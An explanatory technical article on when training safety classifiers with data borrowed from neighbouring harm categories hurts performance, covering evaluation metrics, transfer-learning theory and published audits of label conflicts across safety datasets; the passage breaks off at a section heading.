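# When borrowing training data from related harm categories makes safety classifiers worse

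## Why teams borrow data, and what it means for a classifier to get worse

A safety classifier, also called a guard or guardrail model, decides whether a text, an image or a conversation breaks a safety policy. The policy is a written rule defining what counts as a violation, and most policies sort violations into harm categories such as self-harm, fraud or hateful content. A monitor is a classifier that runs on live traffic or logs and whose flags lead to blocking or human review. OpenAI described one such system in a letter to Canadian authorities. In June 2025 it detected a ChatGPT account belonging to the perpetrator of the Tumbler Ridge shooting in British Columbia. After human review, the company banned the account but did not refer it to the police because it saw no "credible and imminent planning". Engadget's *OpenAI will notify authorities of credible threats* reports that the company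 later promised to report threats even when the user gives no target or date. Policies on threats change, and labels made under the old wording may not fit the new one.

Suppose a company writes a new policy on threats. The policy forbids statements of intent to hurt a real person, including conditional ones, and allows insults, news reports and violent fiction. Reviewers have found 200 violations and labelled 1,800 permitted messages. The company also has two older datasets, one on harassment and one on violence, with 50,000 labelled items in total. Some of those items are threats, but many are not. Threats are the target category, which the classifier is meant to detect, and harassment and violence are the source categories. The company must decide whether to train the classifier on the source data as well as the 2,000 messages labelled under the new policy.

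### Why there are only 200 examples

Serious violations are rare in ordinary traffic. In OpenAI's *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022), which predates ChatGPT, Markov, Zhang and colleagues found self-harm in 0.04% of sampled user prompts and hateful content involving threats in 0.017%. At 0.017%, a team that samples at random has to read about 1.2 million prompts to find 200 examples. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent. This is of the same order as the earlier self-harm figure, but the definitions differ, so the two don't show a trend. Counts of the most severe cases are very small. OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, by its own count as quoted in Bot Mutiny's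 *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). Each referral depends on a decision to refer, so the count is a poor measure of how many threats there were, but it gives some sense of how slowly clear cases accumulate.

Active learning can find rare examples with fewer labels than random sampling. The current model scores a large pool of messages, and annotators label those with high or uncertain scores along with a random share. In the conference version of their paper, Markov and colleagues (2023) report that this raised the share of threatening hateful content among labelled items from 0.03% to 0.67%. At that rate, finding 200 examples would still take about 30,000 labels, and the method needs a model that already works to some extent. Waiting for users to complain is even slower. *LiSA* (2026), which presents a method for adapting guardrails after deployment, assumes that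 failures are sparse and feedback comes as occasional reports, and it describes repeated retraining as often impractical.

Even purpose-built datasets can have far fewer examples of some harms than others. An in-house team at Meta labelled 13,997 prompts for Llama Guard, its 2023 classifier for chatbot conversations. These included 3,915 prompts under criminal planning and 89 under suicide and self-harm (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, *Llama Guard*, 2023). A quarter of the data was used for evaluation, so there were only about 22 self-harm prompts to test on.

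A good classifier usually needs many labeled examples. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the traditional method as curating thousands of examples and letting the model infer the policy from them, without showing it the policy text. The same post concedes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform the newer gpt-oss-safeguard, which reads the policy directly. A team with only 200 violations and 50,000 related items therefore has an obvious reason to try borrowing.

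Markov and colleagues at OpenAI found public datasets useful for getting started, but warn that adding academic data may hurt performance once a team has enough labels of its own. In internal adversarial testing, their model gave high hate scores to text containing the "#" sign, probably because many of the hateful training examples came from academic collections of short tweets.

### Four ways to borrow

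The crudest way to borrow data is to merge everything under one harmful/safe label. Sometimes a team has little choice, because some public datasets have no finer labels, as *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out. In the running example, the message "nobody here can stand you, you pathetic clown" is labelled harmful because it breaks the harassment policy, even though the threats policy allows it. This is a label conflict, where the same content is labelled harmful under one policy and safe under another. A classifier with a single output cannot give a separate answer for each policy.

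A team can instead give each category its own small network (a "head") on a shared model. The shared layers turn the message into a list of numbers, called a representation, and each head turns that representation into a score for its category. OpenAI's 2022 classifier had eight such heads on a GPT model. Markov and colleagues found that separate heads avoided interference between categories better than one deeper network with eight outputs, and used fewer parameters. The clown insult now trains the harassment head but not the threats head. However, training either head also updates the shared layers, and the two heads' updates can pull those layers in opposite directions, which is called a gradient conflict.

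A classifier can also take the policy text as input along with the content, so the same insult can be labelled harmful under one policy and safe under another without contradiction. The model has to learn to use the policy text, so Inan and colleagues varied that text during training. In some examples they deleted random categories that the message did not violate. In others they deleted every category it did violate and changed the label to "safe". *Shieldstral* (2026), a classifier for text and images, uses policy conditioning at a much larger scale, recasting about 54.1 million samples from many datasets as yes/no questions. It pairs the same content with a question whose answer is yes ("Does this content promote violence?") and with others about neighbouring categories, where the answer is no.

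A team can also train in sequence, first on the source data and then on the target data. Inan and colleagues tested whether earlier training on a different set of categories was "helping, or hurting". They took ToxicChat, a benchmark of real conversations between users and a chatbot, and fine-tuned two models on growing shares of its training data: Llama Guard, and the plain Llama2-7b model they had built it from. Llama Guard matched Llama2-7b's full-data performance with 20% of the data, and it stayed ahead when both models had the same amount. Borrowing clearly helped in this case, but this is only one target dataset, and a general safety classifier would already have partly learned its broad notion of toxicity.

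Teams can combine these methods freely. Pooling means training one classifier on target and source data together, and it includes the merged label, the separate outputs and the policy text in the input.

### How to score a classifier

The company needs a score to tell whether any of this made the threats classifier worse. Suppose it sets aside half its labelled messages (100 threats and 900 permitted messages) as a test set and gets the following counts.

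| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Threat (100) | 80 | 20 |
| Permitted (900) | 45 | 855 |

Precision is the share of flagged messages that really are threats: 80 / 125 = 0.64. Recall is the share of threats that the classifier flags: 80 / 100 = 0.80. The false-positive rate is the share of permitted messages that it flags by mistake: 45 / 900 = 0.05. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, their harmonic mean:

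F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.71

Accuracy is nearly useless for evaluating classifiers on rare categories. If a category makes up 0.017% of examples, a classifier that never flags anything is right 99.983% of the time.

All of these numbers belong to one operating point, which is a score threshold and the recall and false-positive rate it gives. *Shieldstral*, for instance, computes a score between 0 and 1 from the model's relative preference for the words "yes" and "no", and flags at 0.5. Borrowed data can raise every score without changing how messages rank. F1 at the old threshold then changes, and a new threshold would undo the damage. Many papers therefore report AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve across thresholds, which measures ranking and needs no chosen threshold. A monitor does need one, so metrics at a fixed threshold matter too.

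Precision also depends on how common threats are, and test sets nearly always contain a higher proportion of violations than real traffic. In a million messages at the 0.017% rate, the classifier from the table would catch 136 of 170 threats and wrongly flag about 50,000 other messages, so roughly one flag in 370 would be real. OpenAI makes the same point by comparing the problem to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. A rise in the false-positive rate from 5% to 6% looks negligible on the test set but would give reviewers 10,000 more messages to check in production.

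Whether a test detects the harm from borrowed data depends on which permitted messages it includes. Inan and colleagues distinguish two ways to score a single category. In "1-vs-all", violations of other categories count as negatives, so a threats classifier that flags an insult makes an error. In "1-vs-benign", only harmless messages count as negatives, and the insults are left out. Inan and colleagues used the second method for commercial classifiers whose fixed categories did not match the dataset, and cautioned that it can produce optimistic results. When a team adds harassment data to a threats classifier's training set, the most predictable damage is that the classifier starts to flag insults, which a 1-vs-benign test cannot detect.

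F1 has a floor that is easy to forget. Consider a classifier that flags everything. Its recall is 1, and its precision equals the share p of harmful items in the test, so

F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

A classifier that flags everything scores an F1 of 0.667 when half the test items are harmful, 0.18 when one in ten is, and practically zero at real traffic rates. An F1 of 0.70 may therefore be respectable on one test and barely better than flagging everything on another. Mo and colleagues built GuardZoo, a benchmark of 32,460 samples that they describe as balanced between safe and unsafe. On its test split, LlamaGuard2-8B scored an F1 of 0.655 on unsafe content before any fine-tuning, less than flagging everything would score on an evenly split test. The model did tell safe from unsafe to some degree, since its accuracy was 67.7% and flagging everything would give about 50%. Its F1 was still lower because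 F1 on a balanced test penalizes over-flagging only lightly. Borrowed data that makes a classifier flag more can therefore raise its F1 on such a test while ruining it as a monitor.

### Transfer gain

With a score chosen, the effect of borrowing is a subtraction. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *ForkMerge*, a study of training on auxiliary tasks, call it transfer gain. In slightly simplified notation:

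TG(λ) = P(target and source data, λ) − P(target data only)

P is the score on the target test set. Training minimises the target loss plus λ times the source loss, so λ is the weight on the source data. Negative transfer means TG < 0. *FairBranch* (Roy, Koutlis and colleagues, 2023) calls the same measure "knowledge gain" and uses accuracy for P, which would be a bad choice for a category as rare as threats. The subtraction is informative only if the two training runs start from the same model, use the same target examples, are tuned with the same care, and differ only in the source data.

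The weight λ deserves more attention than it usually gets, because it can determine whether the same source data helps or hurts. After the company sets its test aside, 1,000 target messages remain for training against 50,000 source items. If every item counts equally, λ is 50 and source data makes up 98% of what the model fits. Say the target-only classifier reaches an F1 of 0.62 and the pooled one 0.57, a transfer gain of −0.05. At λ = 0.1, the pooled classifier might reach 0.65, a gain of +0.03 from the same data. Jiang and colleagues call a loss at some particular λ "weak" negative transfer and a loss at every λ above zero "strong" negative transfer. They found both in image-recognition experiments. With paintings as the target, the gain was positive at small weights and negative at large ones, while with quick line drawings it was negative throughout. A team that has tried only one mixture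 and seen a loss can't yet tell whether a different weight would help.

### Worse than what?

Transfer gain compares the classifier with one trained only on target data. Papers and engineers also use other baselines to judge whether a classifier "got worse", and the same model can be worse than one baseline but not another.

One such baseline is the base model, a general-purpose model that gets the threats policy in its prompt but no safety training. *SafeVision* (2025), which presents an image classifier, ran this comparison on eight categories absent from its training data, including gambling, guns and cults. Every model received the policy and four worked examples in text. Existing specialised image guards did much worse than ordinary vision-language models, and SafeVision about matched the ordinary ones. When a guard does worse than the base model, training on fixed categories has somewhat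 weakened its ability to follow a new policy. The comparison doesn't show whether harassment data would help a classifier that also trains on the threats. The result also depends heavily on the base model. When Inan and colleagues tried plain Llama2-7b on ToxicChat without training, it produced only malformed answers and they scored it as zero, against an AUPRC of 0.626 for Llama Guard.

A pooled classifier can also be compared with a specialist, which is trained for one category or a small group of them. Mo and colleagues trained specialists for five domains at three model sizes and compared each with a single model of the same size trained on everything. The specialists scored higher in 11 of the 15 comparisons. The widest gap was in agent safety, where the smallest specialist scored 94.4 against 80.6 (F1 averaged over the domain's categories, in percent). On social risks, the single model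 scored two to three points higher at the two larger sizes. Some of the specialists' advantage may come from having fewer categories to choose between, rather than from avoiding data that hurts performance. A specialist in physical harm is also trained on borrowed data, from the neighbouring categories in its group. A pooled threats classifier could therefore score below that specialist and still have a positive transfer gain over training on threats alone.

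The last baseline is the same classifier before it was updated. After an update, the classifier may do well on the new category but worse on older ones. Mo and colleagues fine-tuned single models on the five domains one after another and saw their category-level scores fall after the updates, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. In the running example, the company fine-tunes its existing harassment classifier on the threats data, and recall rises on threats but falls on harassment. The transfer gain for threats is still positive, so the company will notice the loss only if it has kept its old harassment test set and runs it again after the update.

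## What learning theory says about when extra data hurts

A classifier trained on 1,000 messages depends a good deal on which messages the annotators labeled. Another random sample would have produced a somewhat different decision boundary, the line between what the classifier flags and what it passes. This variation across samples is the variance, and it shrinks as the training set grows. Adding 50,000 harassment and violence messages makes the boundary much more stable, but it also shifts the boundary toward the one the older policies set. That shift is the bias, and adding more data of the same kind doesn't shrink it. Borrowing helps if it reduces the error from variance by more than it increases the error from bias. Otherwise the result is negative transfer.

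A classifier trained on a small target set has more variance for extra data to reduce, so the same source data can help a team with 200 labels and hurt a team with 20,000. Markov and colleagues' warning about academic data fits this pattern.

### Two policies with different cutoffs

Suppose every message has a severity between 0 and 1, messages are spread evenly over that range, and the classifier can measure severity perfectly. The source policy flags every message above 0.4, and the target policy flags every message above 0.6. The policies agree on 80% of messages. Between 0.4 and 0.6, annotators label every source message harmful and every target message safe.

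A classifier that sees only the message has to give one answer for the whole band. If it minimises training errors, it takes the majority label there. Both datasets have a fifth of their items in the band, so the source label becomes the majority once source items outnumber target items. The classifier then flags the entire band. Under the target policy, this is a mistake on 20% of all content and a third of the safe content (0.2 out of 0.6). Recall stays at 100%, so a team that looked only at recall would not notice the problem. Precision falls to two thirds and F1 from 1 to 0.8. If the source policy were the lenient one, with the cutoffs swapped, the pooled classifier would instead miss a third of the violations.

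After the flip, more source data changes nothing. A larger model doesn't help, because the two datasets contain the same content with opposite labels. Weighting does help, because the result depends on the total weight on each side. Any source weight λ below 1 keeps the band safe. Training on ten target examples alone would also do better than pooling. With those ten examples, a learner that puts its cutoff halfway between the most severe safe example and the least severe harmful one would be wrong on about 5% of content on average.

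The example makes target-only training look better than it would in practice, because the classifier is given the severity of each message. A real classifier has to learn severity from text, and harassment data can help a lot with that even if its cutoff is wrong.

If the classifier receives the policy along with the message, the labels in the two datasets no longer conflict. A message of severity 0.5 is harmful when the stated cutoff is 0.4 and safe when it is 0.6. The rule "flag if the severity exceeds the stated cutoff" fits every label in both datasets, so the classifier can still learn about severity from the source data. But it could fit the labels equally well by using the policy text only to tell the policies apart and learning a separate boundary for each. The source data would then not help it learn the target boundary. Experiments with policy text in the input are needed to determine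 which rule a model learns.

### A bound for mixed training data

Real policies differ in more than one number, so it is useful to have a version of the argument that doesn't need a severity scale. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit on target error for learners that train on a weighted mix. The learner has m labelled examples, and a share β of them comes from the target. From a fixed family of classifiers it picks the one that minimises

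α × (training error on target data) + (1 − α) × (training error on source data)

In terms of the source weight λ in the definition of transfer gain, α = 1/(1 + λ). Equal counting in the running example (λ = 50) gives α ≈ 0.02, and λ = 0.1 gives α ≈ 0.91. With probability at least 1 − δ, the target error of the chosen classifier is at most

E* + 4 · √(α²/β + (1 − α)²/(1 − β)) · √((2d ln(2(m + 1)) + 2 ln(8/δ)) / m) + 2(1 − α) · (D/2 + J)

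plus a correction for estimating D from a finite sample, which is small if unlabelled content is plentiful.

E* is the lowest target error that any classifier in the family can reach.

The middle term is the variance, where d is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way. It measures how flexible the family is. The first square root depends only on the weights and equals 1, its minimum, when every example counts equally. In the running example, it rises to √51, or about 7, when the company ignores its source data by setting α to 1. Borrowing can therefore cut the variance term by a factor of about seven.

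The last term is the bias, and it vanishes at α = 1. D measures how much the source and target content differ, regardless of labels. Any two classifiers in the family disagree on some fraction of source content and some fraction of target content, and D is twice the largest gap between those fractions. A team can roughly estimate D without any labels by training a classifier to tell source messages from target messages. The more accurate that classifier is, the larger the estimate.

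J (λ in the paper's notation) is the lowest sum of source error rate and target error rate that any single classifier in the family can achieve. In the two-cutoff example, a cutoff of 0.5 is wrong on 10% of source content and 10% of target content, and no other cutoff has a lower total, so J = 0.2. D is 0 because the source and target content are identical. Any other dataset distance that ignores labels would also be 0, which would make this source look perfect.

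Estimating J requires target labels, and Ben-David and colleagues concede that a team with enough target labels to estimate J accurately wouldn't have needed to borrow data.

They also work out which α minimises the bound, leaving out constants and logarithms. Write A for D/2 + J. Once there are d/A² target examples, the best α is 1, and the learner should ignore even an infinite supply of source data. With d = 1,601 and A = 0.715, which they chose to resemble their own experiments, this threshold is about 3,130 target examples. With the same values, the best α for 1,000 target and 50,000 source examples is about 0.11. That is several times the weight the target would get if every example counted equally, though source data still makes up most of the mix. In the two-cutoff example, d is 1 and A is 0.2, so the source stops being worth using at 25 target examples.

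Ben-David and colleagues tested the idea by training linear classifiers to separate positive from negative Amazon reviews of clothing, borrowing reviews of other products such as books and DVDs. More distant products gave higher error, and more target data raised the best α. The α that minimised an approximate version of the bound also gave low test error. However, they left J out of that calculation, reasoning that one good classifier probably exists for all products because words of praise indicate a positive review whatever the product. We can't assume the same for safety policies. The harassment policy forbids insults that the threats policy allows, so J may well be the largest part of A, and it is the part that a team can't estimate from unlabelled data.

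### Error that falls and then rises

Whether a source helps or hurts can depend on how much of its data is added. De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues (2023) found in *The Value of Out-of-Distribution Data* that the first examples from a source can lower the target error, and further examples from the same source can then raise it above where it started.

Their simplest case uses Fisher's linear discriminant. With one measurement per item and equally common classes, this method averages the measurements in each class and puts the cutoff halfway between the two averages. In the target data, the classes form bell curves around −μ and +μ with standard deviation σ, so the right cutoff is 0. The source data has the same shape but sits Δ further to the right, so the right cutoff there is Δ. A learner that pools n target and m source examples gets a cutoff with

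mean = Δ · m/(n + m), variance = σ²/(n + m)

The expected squared distance from the right cutoff is the square of that mean plus the variance. When m is small, the squared bias is only about (Δm/n)², while the variance starts falling immediately, so the first source examples help if Δ is smaller than roughly σ. As m grows, the variance approaches zero and the cutoff approaches Δ, leaving a squared error of Δ². By this measure, unlimited source data is worse than none once n exceeds (σ/Δ)², which has the same form as the d/A² in the earlier bound.

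With n = 100 target examples, μ = 5, σ = 10 and Δ = 1.6, the error is lowest at m = 28 source examples, but the effect is tiny. The formula gives an error of 30.94% with no source data, 30.93% at m = 28, 30.95% at m = 100, and 31.08% as m grows without limit. Smaller target sets produce larger changes. With n = 4, μ = σ = 1 and Δ = 0.5, the error is 18.6% with no source data, 18.0% with four source examples, and 18.8% as m grows without limit. Pooling does worse than using the four target examples alone only when there are more than 50 source examples.

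The image experiments show the same pattern in small neural networks. In one, the target data were 100 small photographs of birds and cats from the CIFAR-10 collection, and the source data were photographs of birds and cats rotated by a fixed angle. For small rotations, more source images kept lowering the error. For rotations of 60° and 135°, the error fell at first but had risen again by 20 source images per target image. With a smaller network and a rotation of 135°, the error was higher with 50 source images per target image than with none. In a frog-versus-horse task, mildly blurred source images helped throughout, but heavily blurred ones helped only in small numbers. Sketches also helped only in small numbers when the target data were 30 photographs of dogs, elephants and horses.

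This doesn't happen with every source. De Silva and colleagues used 100 CIFAR-10 photographs from ten classes as the target and added photographs of the same classes from ImageNet, a larger collection, as the source. The error kept falling, though more slowly than it would have with extra target images.

They also tried the usual remedies, with birds and cats as the target and ships and trucks as the source. Pre-training the network on 14,000 other images of birds and cats lowered the overall error, as did random cropping and flipping, but the error still rose as source images were added. Tuning the training settings on a target-only validation set didn't prevent this either. Extra source images stopped doing damage when the two sets were weighted, using knowledge of which images came from the source and a search for the best α. On the CIFAR-10 tasks, the best α was very close to 1 but never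 exactly 1, so even a poor source helped slightly.

De Silva and colleagues regard this remedy as idealised because people who assemble large datasets often don't know which items are foreign. But a team that borrows harassment data knows which items it borrowed, so it can realistically use the remedy if it can spare some target labels for choosing α.

They also compared the Ben-David bound with the true error of their discriminant and found that the bound doesn't reproduce the dip in the error. Its values are useless as predictions, because with 100 target examples and no source data, the variance term alone is more than 2, and an error rate can't exceed 1. The bound is more useful for identifying which quantities matter than for calculating the error.

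### Whether a learner can find the good sources by itself

In *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for MultiTask Learning*, Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020) proved that, in general, no training algorithm can be guaranteed to identify which of many candidate sources are useful. This holds even under assumptions more generous than a safety team can usually make.

The setting has N source datasets of n examples each, and possibly some target examples. The same classifier is best for every dataset, which rules out the conflict in the two-cutoff example. The sources differ only in how informative they are, which is measured by a transfer exponent ρ. If a classifier's error on the source exceeds the best possible error by e, its error on the target exceeds the best possible by at most a constant times e^(1/ρ). At ρ = 1, source examples are about as good as target examples. At ρ = 2, 10,000 source examples help roughly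 as much as 100 target examples, and at infinite ρ they may not help at all. The remaining assumption is about label noise, which is described by an exponent b between 0 and 1 (β in the paper), where 1 means low noise.

At b = 1, pooling all the data is close to optimal. At any noise level, a learner given a ranking of the sources from most to least relevant can also come close to the best achievable error. But when b is below 1 and there are enough sources, no learner without a ranking can guarantee a better rate than the target examples alone would give, even on data where a learner with the ranking could reach any desired accuracy. Hanneke and Kpotufe also constructed a case where pooling fails with a single source, even though the source and target share the same best classifier. If the source is large enough, the pooled classifier's error stays at least 25 percentage points above the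 best possible, while training on the target alone reduces the error.

The proof of the main result uses one kind of item whose correct label is unknown. A few good sources contain only this item, always correctly labeled, while many noisy sources contain it rarely, with labels that are nearly coin flips. By chance, some noisy sources will consist of n copies of the item, all with the same wrong label. Such a source looks exactly like a good source would if the other label were correct. If there are enough noisy sources, these misleading ones far outnumber the good ones, and counting labels or unanimous sources no longer identifies the correct label.

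This probably shouldn't worry a team with a handful of datasets much, such as the company in the running example, which has two. The original proof required n to be below 2/b − 1, which at b = 0.5 means at most two examples per source. In *When More Data Doesn't Help*, Hanneke and Xu (2026) removed that restriction and showed that the impossibility holds for arbitrarily large n. But their construction needs at least n^(nb/(1 − b)) sources, which is ten billion for b = 0.5 and n = 10. They point out that all known results of this kind need exponentially many sources, and that with very few sources, pooling is nearly as good as any other method.

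The company faces an obstacle that the theorem assumes away. Suppose it has two source datasets, one labelled with a cutoff of 0.4 and the other with a cutoff of 0.6, and no target labels. The target policy might match either of them. The data would look the same in both cases, so no algorithm could work out which source is harmful to train on, even with unlimited source data and unlabelled target messages. A few target labels would show which one it is. Each randomly chosen target message has a one-in-five chance of falling between the two cutoffs, where the sources' labels differ, so 14 correctly labelled messages give a better than 95% chance of at least one there.

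A person who reads the policies could produce the ranking of sources that Hanneke and Kpotufe need without using any labels. The ranking doesn't have to be exact, because swapping two sources does no harm if both belong in the training mix or both belong outside it.

### Different content, different base rates, different rules

Borrowed data can differ from target data in its content, how common violations are, and the rule annotators applied. A harassment dataset will often differ in all three ways, and each difference needs its own remedy.

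Content differs when, for example, the source messages come from public forums and the target messages come from chatbot conversations, but both use the same definition of a threat. This difference is often harmless. In an example from Hanneke and Kpotufe, source items are spread evenly between 0 and 2, target items are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct cutoff is 0.5 for both. A learner can locate the cutoff from source items at the same rate as from target items, up to a constant factor. Common divergence measures nevertheless equal 1/4, which wrongly suggests a lasting penalty.

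Borrowed data can hurt when the classifier is too simple to fit both kinds of content. For example, a classifier that gives each word one fixed weight can't treat "kill" as harmless in a discussion of a video game and alarming in a message to a former partner. A larger model can solve this problem by using the context. More target data helps in any case, but more source data helps only if it resembles the content that the target classifier will classify.

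Base rates matter because a classifier's score reflects how common violations were in its training data. Suppose that threats make up half of the source messages but 1% of the target messages, and that threats look the same in both sets, as do permitted messages. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a message is a threat are the base odds multiplied by the strength of the evidence in the message. The base odds are 1 to 1 in the source and 1 to 99 in the target. A message that a well-calibrated source classifier scores at 0.5 therefore has only a 1% chance of being a threat in target traffic, and a score of 0.99 corresponds to an even chance.

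Training a larger model or adding more source data wouldn't correct the base rate. But the classifier still ranks the messages in the right order, so the team can fix the problem by moving the threshold or rescaling the scores. This requires only an estimate of how common threats are in the team's own traffic.

Different labelling rules are the hardest case. When two policies label the same item differently, a classifier of any size that isn't told which policy applies can't match both labels. Adding source data leaves the error unchanged or increases it. Adding target data helps, but only by outweighing the source labels in the disputed region, where the source data then contributes nothing. The team can also remove the conflict by relabelling or dropping the disputed items, giving each policy its own output, or adding the policy text to the input.

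If all the source items are forum posts and all the target items are chats, a large model may learn to apply the strict rule to posts and the lenient rule to chats without being given a policy. The difference in content then reduces the damage from the difference in rules. But the classifier is relying on a shortcut, and it will apply the wrong rule when a user pastes a forum post into a chat. The high hate scores that OpenAI's early classifier gave to "#" probably came from a related shortcut.

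### What the theory can't show about large pretrained models

A language model with billions of weights can fit far more arbitrary labels than the 51,000 in the running example. With d that large, the variance term in the Ben-David bound is above 1, so the bound is true but uninformative. The bound is also only an upper limit, so a large A allows for negative transfer but does not guarantee it.

The theory also assumes that the learner starts from nothing and picks the classifier with the lowest weighted training error. A pretrained model already encodes some information about what a threat is. This may leave less variance for borrowed data to remove, so borrowing would help less and hurt sooner. It could equally mean that the model needs only a few target labels to find the right boundary, so a bad source would do little harm. The theorems don't establish which is right. The pre-training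 experiment by De Silva and colleagues favours the first view, but it used a small image network, so it is weak evidence about language models.

These theorems also bound the overall error rate, which is as uninformative as accuracy when violations are rare. A classifier could satisfy even a very tight bound while catching no violations. None of these results directly addresses recall at a low false-positive rate, which a monitor needs.

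One part of the argument does apply to models of any size. When a message gets different labels under two policies, a classifier that isn't given the policy as input is wrong under one of them. If this happens for 10% of the content the two datasets share, the classifier's error rates on that content under the two policies add up to at least 10%.

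## Audits of labels across safety datasets

The unavoidable error that label conflicts cause in a classifier depends on how common the conflicts are. Relabelling one policy's items under the other would measure this. Several published audits do something similar, though they don't all count the same thing.

### Nine datasets under one taxonomy

Mo and colleagues built GuardZoo from 32,460 conversations taken from nine datasets. Aegis 2.0 (9,219 items), WildGuardMix (6,939) and ToxicChat (4,984) contributed the most, and three small datasets cover AI agents. The datasets categorized harms differently, so Mo and colleagues first merged overlapping categories, such as WildGuardMix's "violence and physical harm" and BeaverTails' "violence, aiding and abetting", which left 19 categories. They then merged categories that often occurred together, such as hate speech and discrimination, and ended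 with 15.

Mo and colleagues had three language models from different companies relabel every conversation as safe or unsafe and list the categories that each unsafe one violated. They accepted a label only if all three models agreed on both points, which happened for 20,133 conversations. Human annotators chose the final labels for the other 12,327 (38%), using the category definitions and examples. In the finished benchmark, 35.17% of the unsafe conversations belong to more than one category.

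The 38% figure is the share of items on which three models disagreed when applying the same new taxonomy. It doesn't measure how much the safety datasets disagree with each other, because it doesn't use their original labels. The test for agreement is also strict. If two models list fraud and the third lists fraud and cyberattack, the item goes to the annotators even though all three models consider it harmful. Mo and colleagues don't report how many disputes were of this kind. They also don't report how often the final label differed from the original one, which a team borrowing the data would most want to know.

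The count can also miss conflicts, because three models may agree with each other but not with the policy behind the original label. How much models agree also depends on the subject. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026), every judge model rated fewer than 10% of the violence queries as safe, but on another set of queries one model was a clear outlier.

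The 38% figure is more useful for estimating labour. At that rate, relabelling the 50,000 source items in the running example would require people to read about 19,000 of them.

### Public labels against one written policy

Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) give a better measure of label conflict in *Iris Content Guard*, which presents a classifier for reviewing logged conversations under a policy with 14 harm categories. Before testing the classifier on public benchmarks, they checked whether the benchmark labels fitted that policy. Two language models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, judged each item using the policy, and the team counted a conflict only when both models contradicted the original label. They found conflicts in 16.0% of user requests and 16.2% of assistant responses, nearly all on items that the benchmarks labelled harmful.

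| | Labelled harmful | In conflict | Labelled safe | In conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 2,574 | 792 (31%) | 3,008 | 99 (3%) |
| Responses | 3,331 | 1,100 (33%) | 4,319 | 142 (3%) |

The Iris policy, at least as the two judges applied it, is therefore more lenient than the policies behind the benchmarks. This is probably partly because the Iris policy has no category for copyright or misinformation, while GuardZoo's taxonomy has both. An item labelled harmful only on one of those grounds would conflict with the Iris policy. The conflict rate ranged from 2.5% for the responses in XSTest, which tests for exaggerated caution, to 41.8% for the requests in HarmBench, all of which are labelled harmful.

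Suppose a classifier learned the public response labels perfectly and a team used it to enforce the Iris policy. If the judges' verdicts are correct, it would flag 3,331 responses, of which 2,231 would be violations, and miss another 142 violations. Its recall would be 94%, its precision 67% and its F1 0.78. The same calculation for requests gives an F1 of 0.80. The loss is almost entirely in precision, as in the two-cutoff example with a strict source policy.

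F1 stays the same when predictions and labels swap places, so a classifier that followed the Iris policy perfectly would also score only about 0.8 against the original labels. Iris Content Guard had a mean F1 of 0.82 on both requests and responses before filtering, and 0.94 and 0.93 afterwards. Shieldstral had the highest means on the original labels (0.819 and 0.853) but fell behind Iris on the filtered ones (0.874 and 0.904). Label conflict in a test set can thus change which classifier looks better. Similarly, if the company in the running example measures transfer gain with test labels that date from the old harassment policy, adding harassment data will look like an improvement.

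How far can we trust the two judges? Requiring both to object makes the count conservative, but they may share blind spots. Their scores on Iris's own test set imply that each missed about one in eight harmful requests and 6–8% of harmful responses. Some of the conflicts are probably judge errors, then, but error rates like these can't easily account for a third of the harmful response labels. (A panel of language models labelled the responses in that test set, which may flatter the judges.)

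A conflict rate depends on both the dataset and the policy used to judge it. For *Paved with True Intents* (2026), human annotators relabelled prompts from WildGuardMix and matched the original label on 72.5%. They changed 15.2% of the prompts from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. In the Iris audit, the requests in WildGuardMix's test set produced 213 conflicts on harmful labels and 25 on safe ones. The dataset is therefore much too strict by the Iris policy but slightly too lenient by the annotators' judgement. The annotators also changed safe labels to harmful more often on adversarial prompts, which disguise their intent (18.7%, against 7.0% for other prompts).

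Discard rates in papers on data cleaning don't measure how often labels conflict. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DT-Guard*, pooled 1.9 million public items, compared the labels with a language model's and kept 58.46%. They report dropping an item only when experts rejected a correction on which the model had been unanimous. That would have required experts to read almost 800,000 items, so the discarded 41.5% probably includes items removed by other kinds of filtering. Nahin, Askari and colleagues (2026), in *SAFELENS*, discarded between 27% and 80% of each class in a video safety dataset. Their filter estimated whether training on an item would improve results on a validation set, and an item with a correct label can fail that test.

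### Labels for prompts and labels for exchanges

Datasets can also conflict because their annotators judged different things. A request for bomb-making instructions is harmful as a prompt, but the exchange is safe if the assistant refuses. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two people and a language model labelled 1,050 exchanges as a whole, and all three agreed on 90% of them. Labels based on the prompt alone matched these labels only 57–63% of the time. In the full collection, 53% of the 6,000 prompts were labelled malicious, but only 509 prompts (8.5%) drew a harmful response from any of the models tested.

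The annotators agreed with each other too well for careless labelling to explain much of this gap. A team that borrows prompt labels to train a classifier of whole exchanges would teach it to flag refusals. This mistake is fairly easy to avoid, because a dataset's documentation normally states what its annotators judged. Iris Content Guard, for instance, has separate sets of outputs for requests and responses.

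The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) suggests that labeling policies vary more across datasets for prompts than for responses. It attributes this to borderline prompts, which some benchmarks label safe on the assumption that the model will answer safely, while others label them unsafe. The Iris audit found similar conflict rates for prompts and responses (16.0% and 16.2%), but it compared each benchmark with one policy, not with the other benchmarks.

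### Missing labels that become wrong labels

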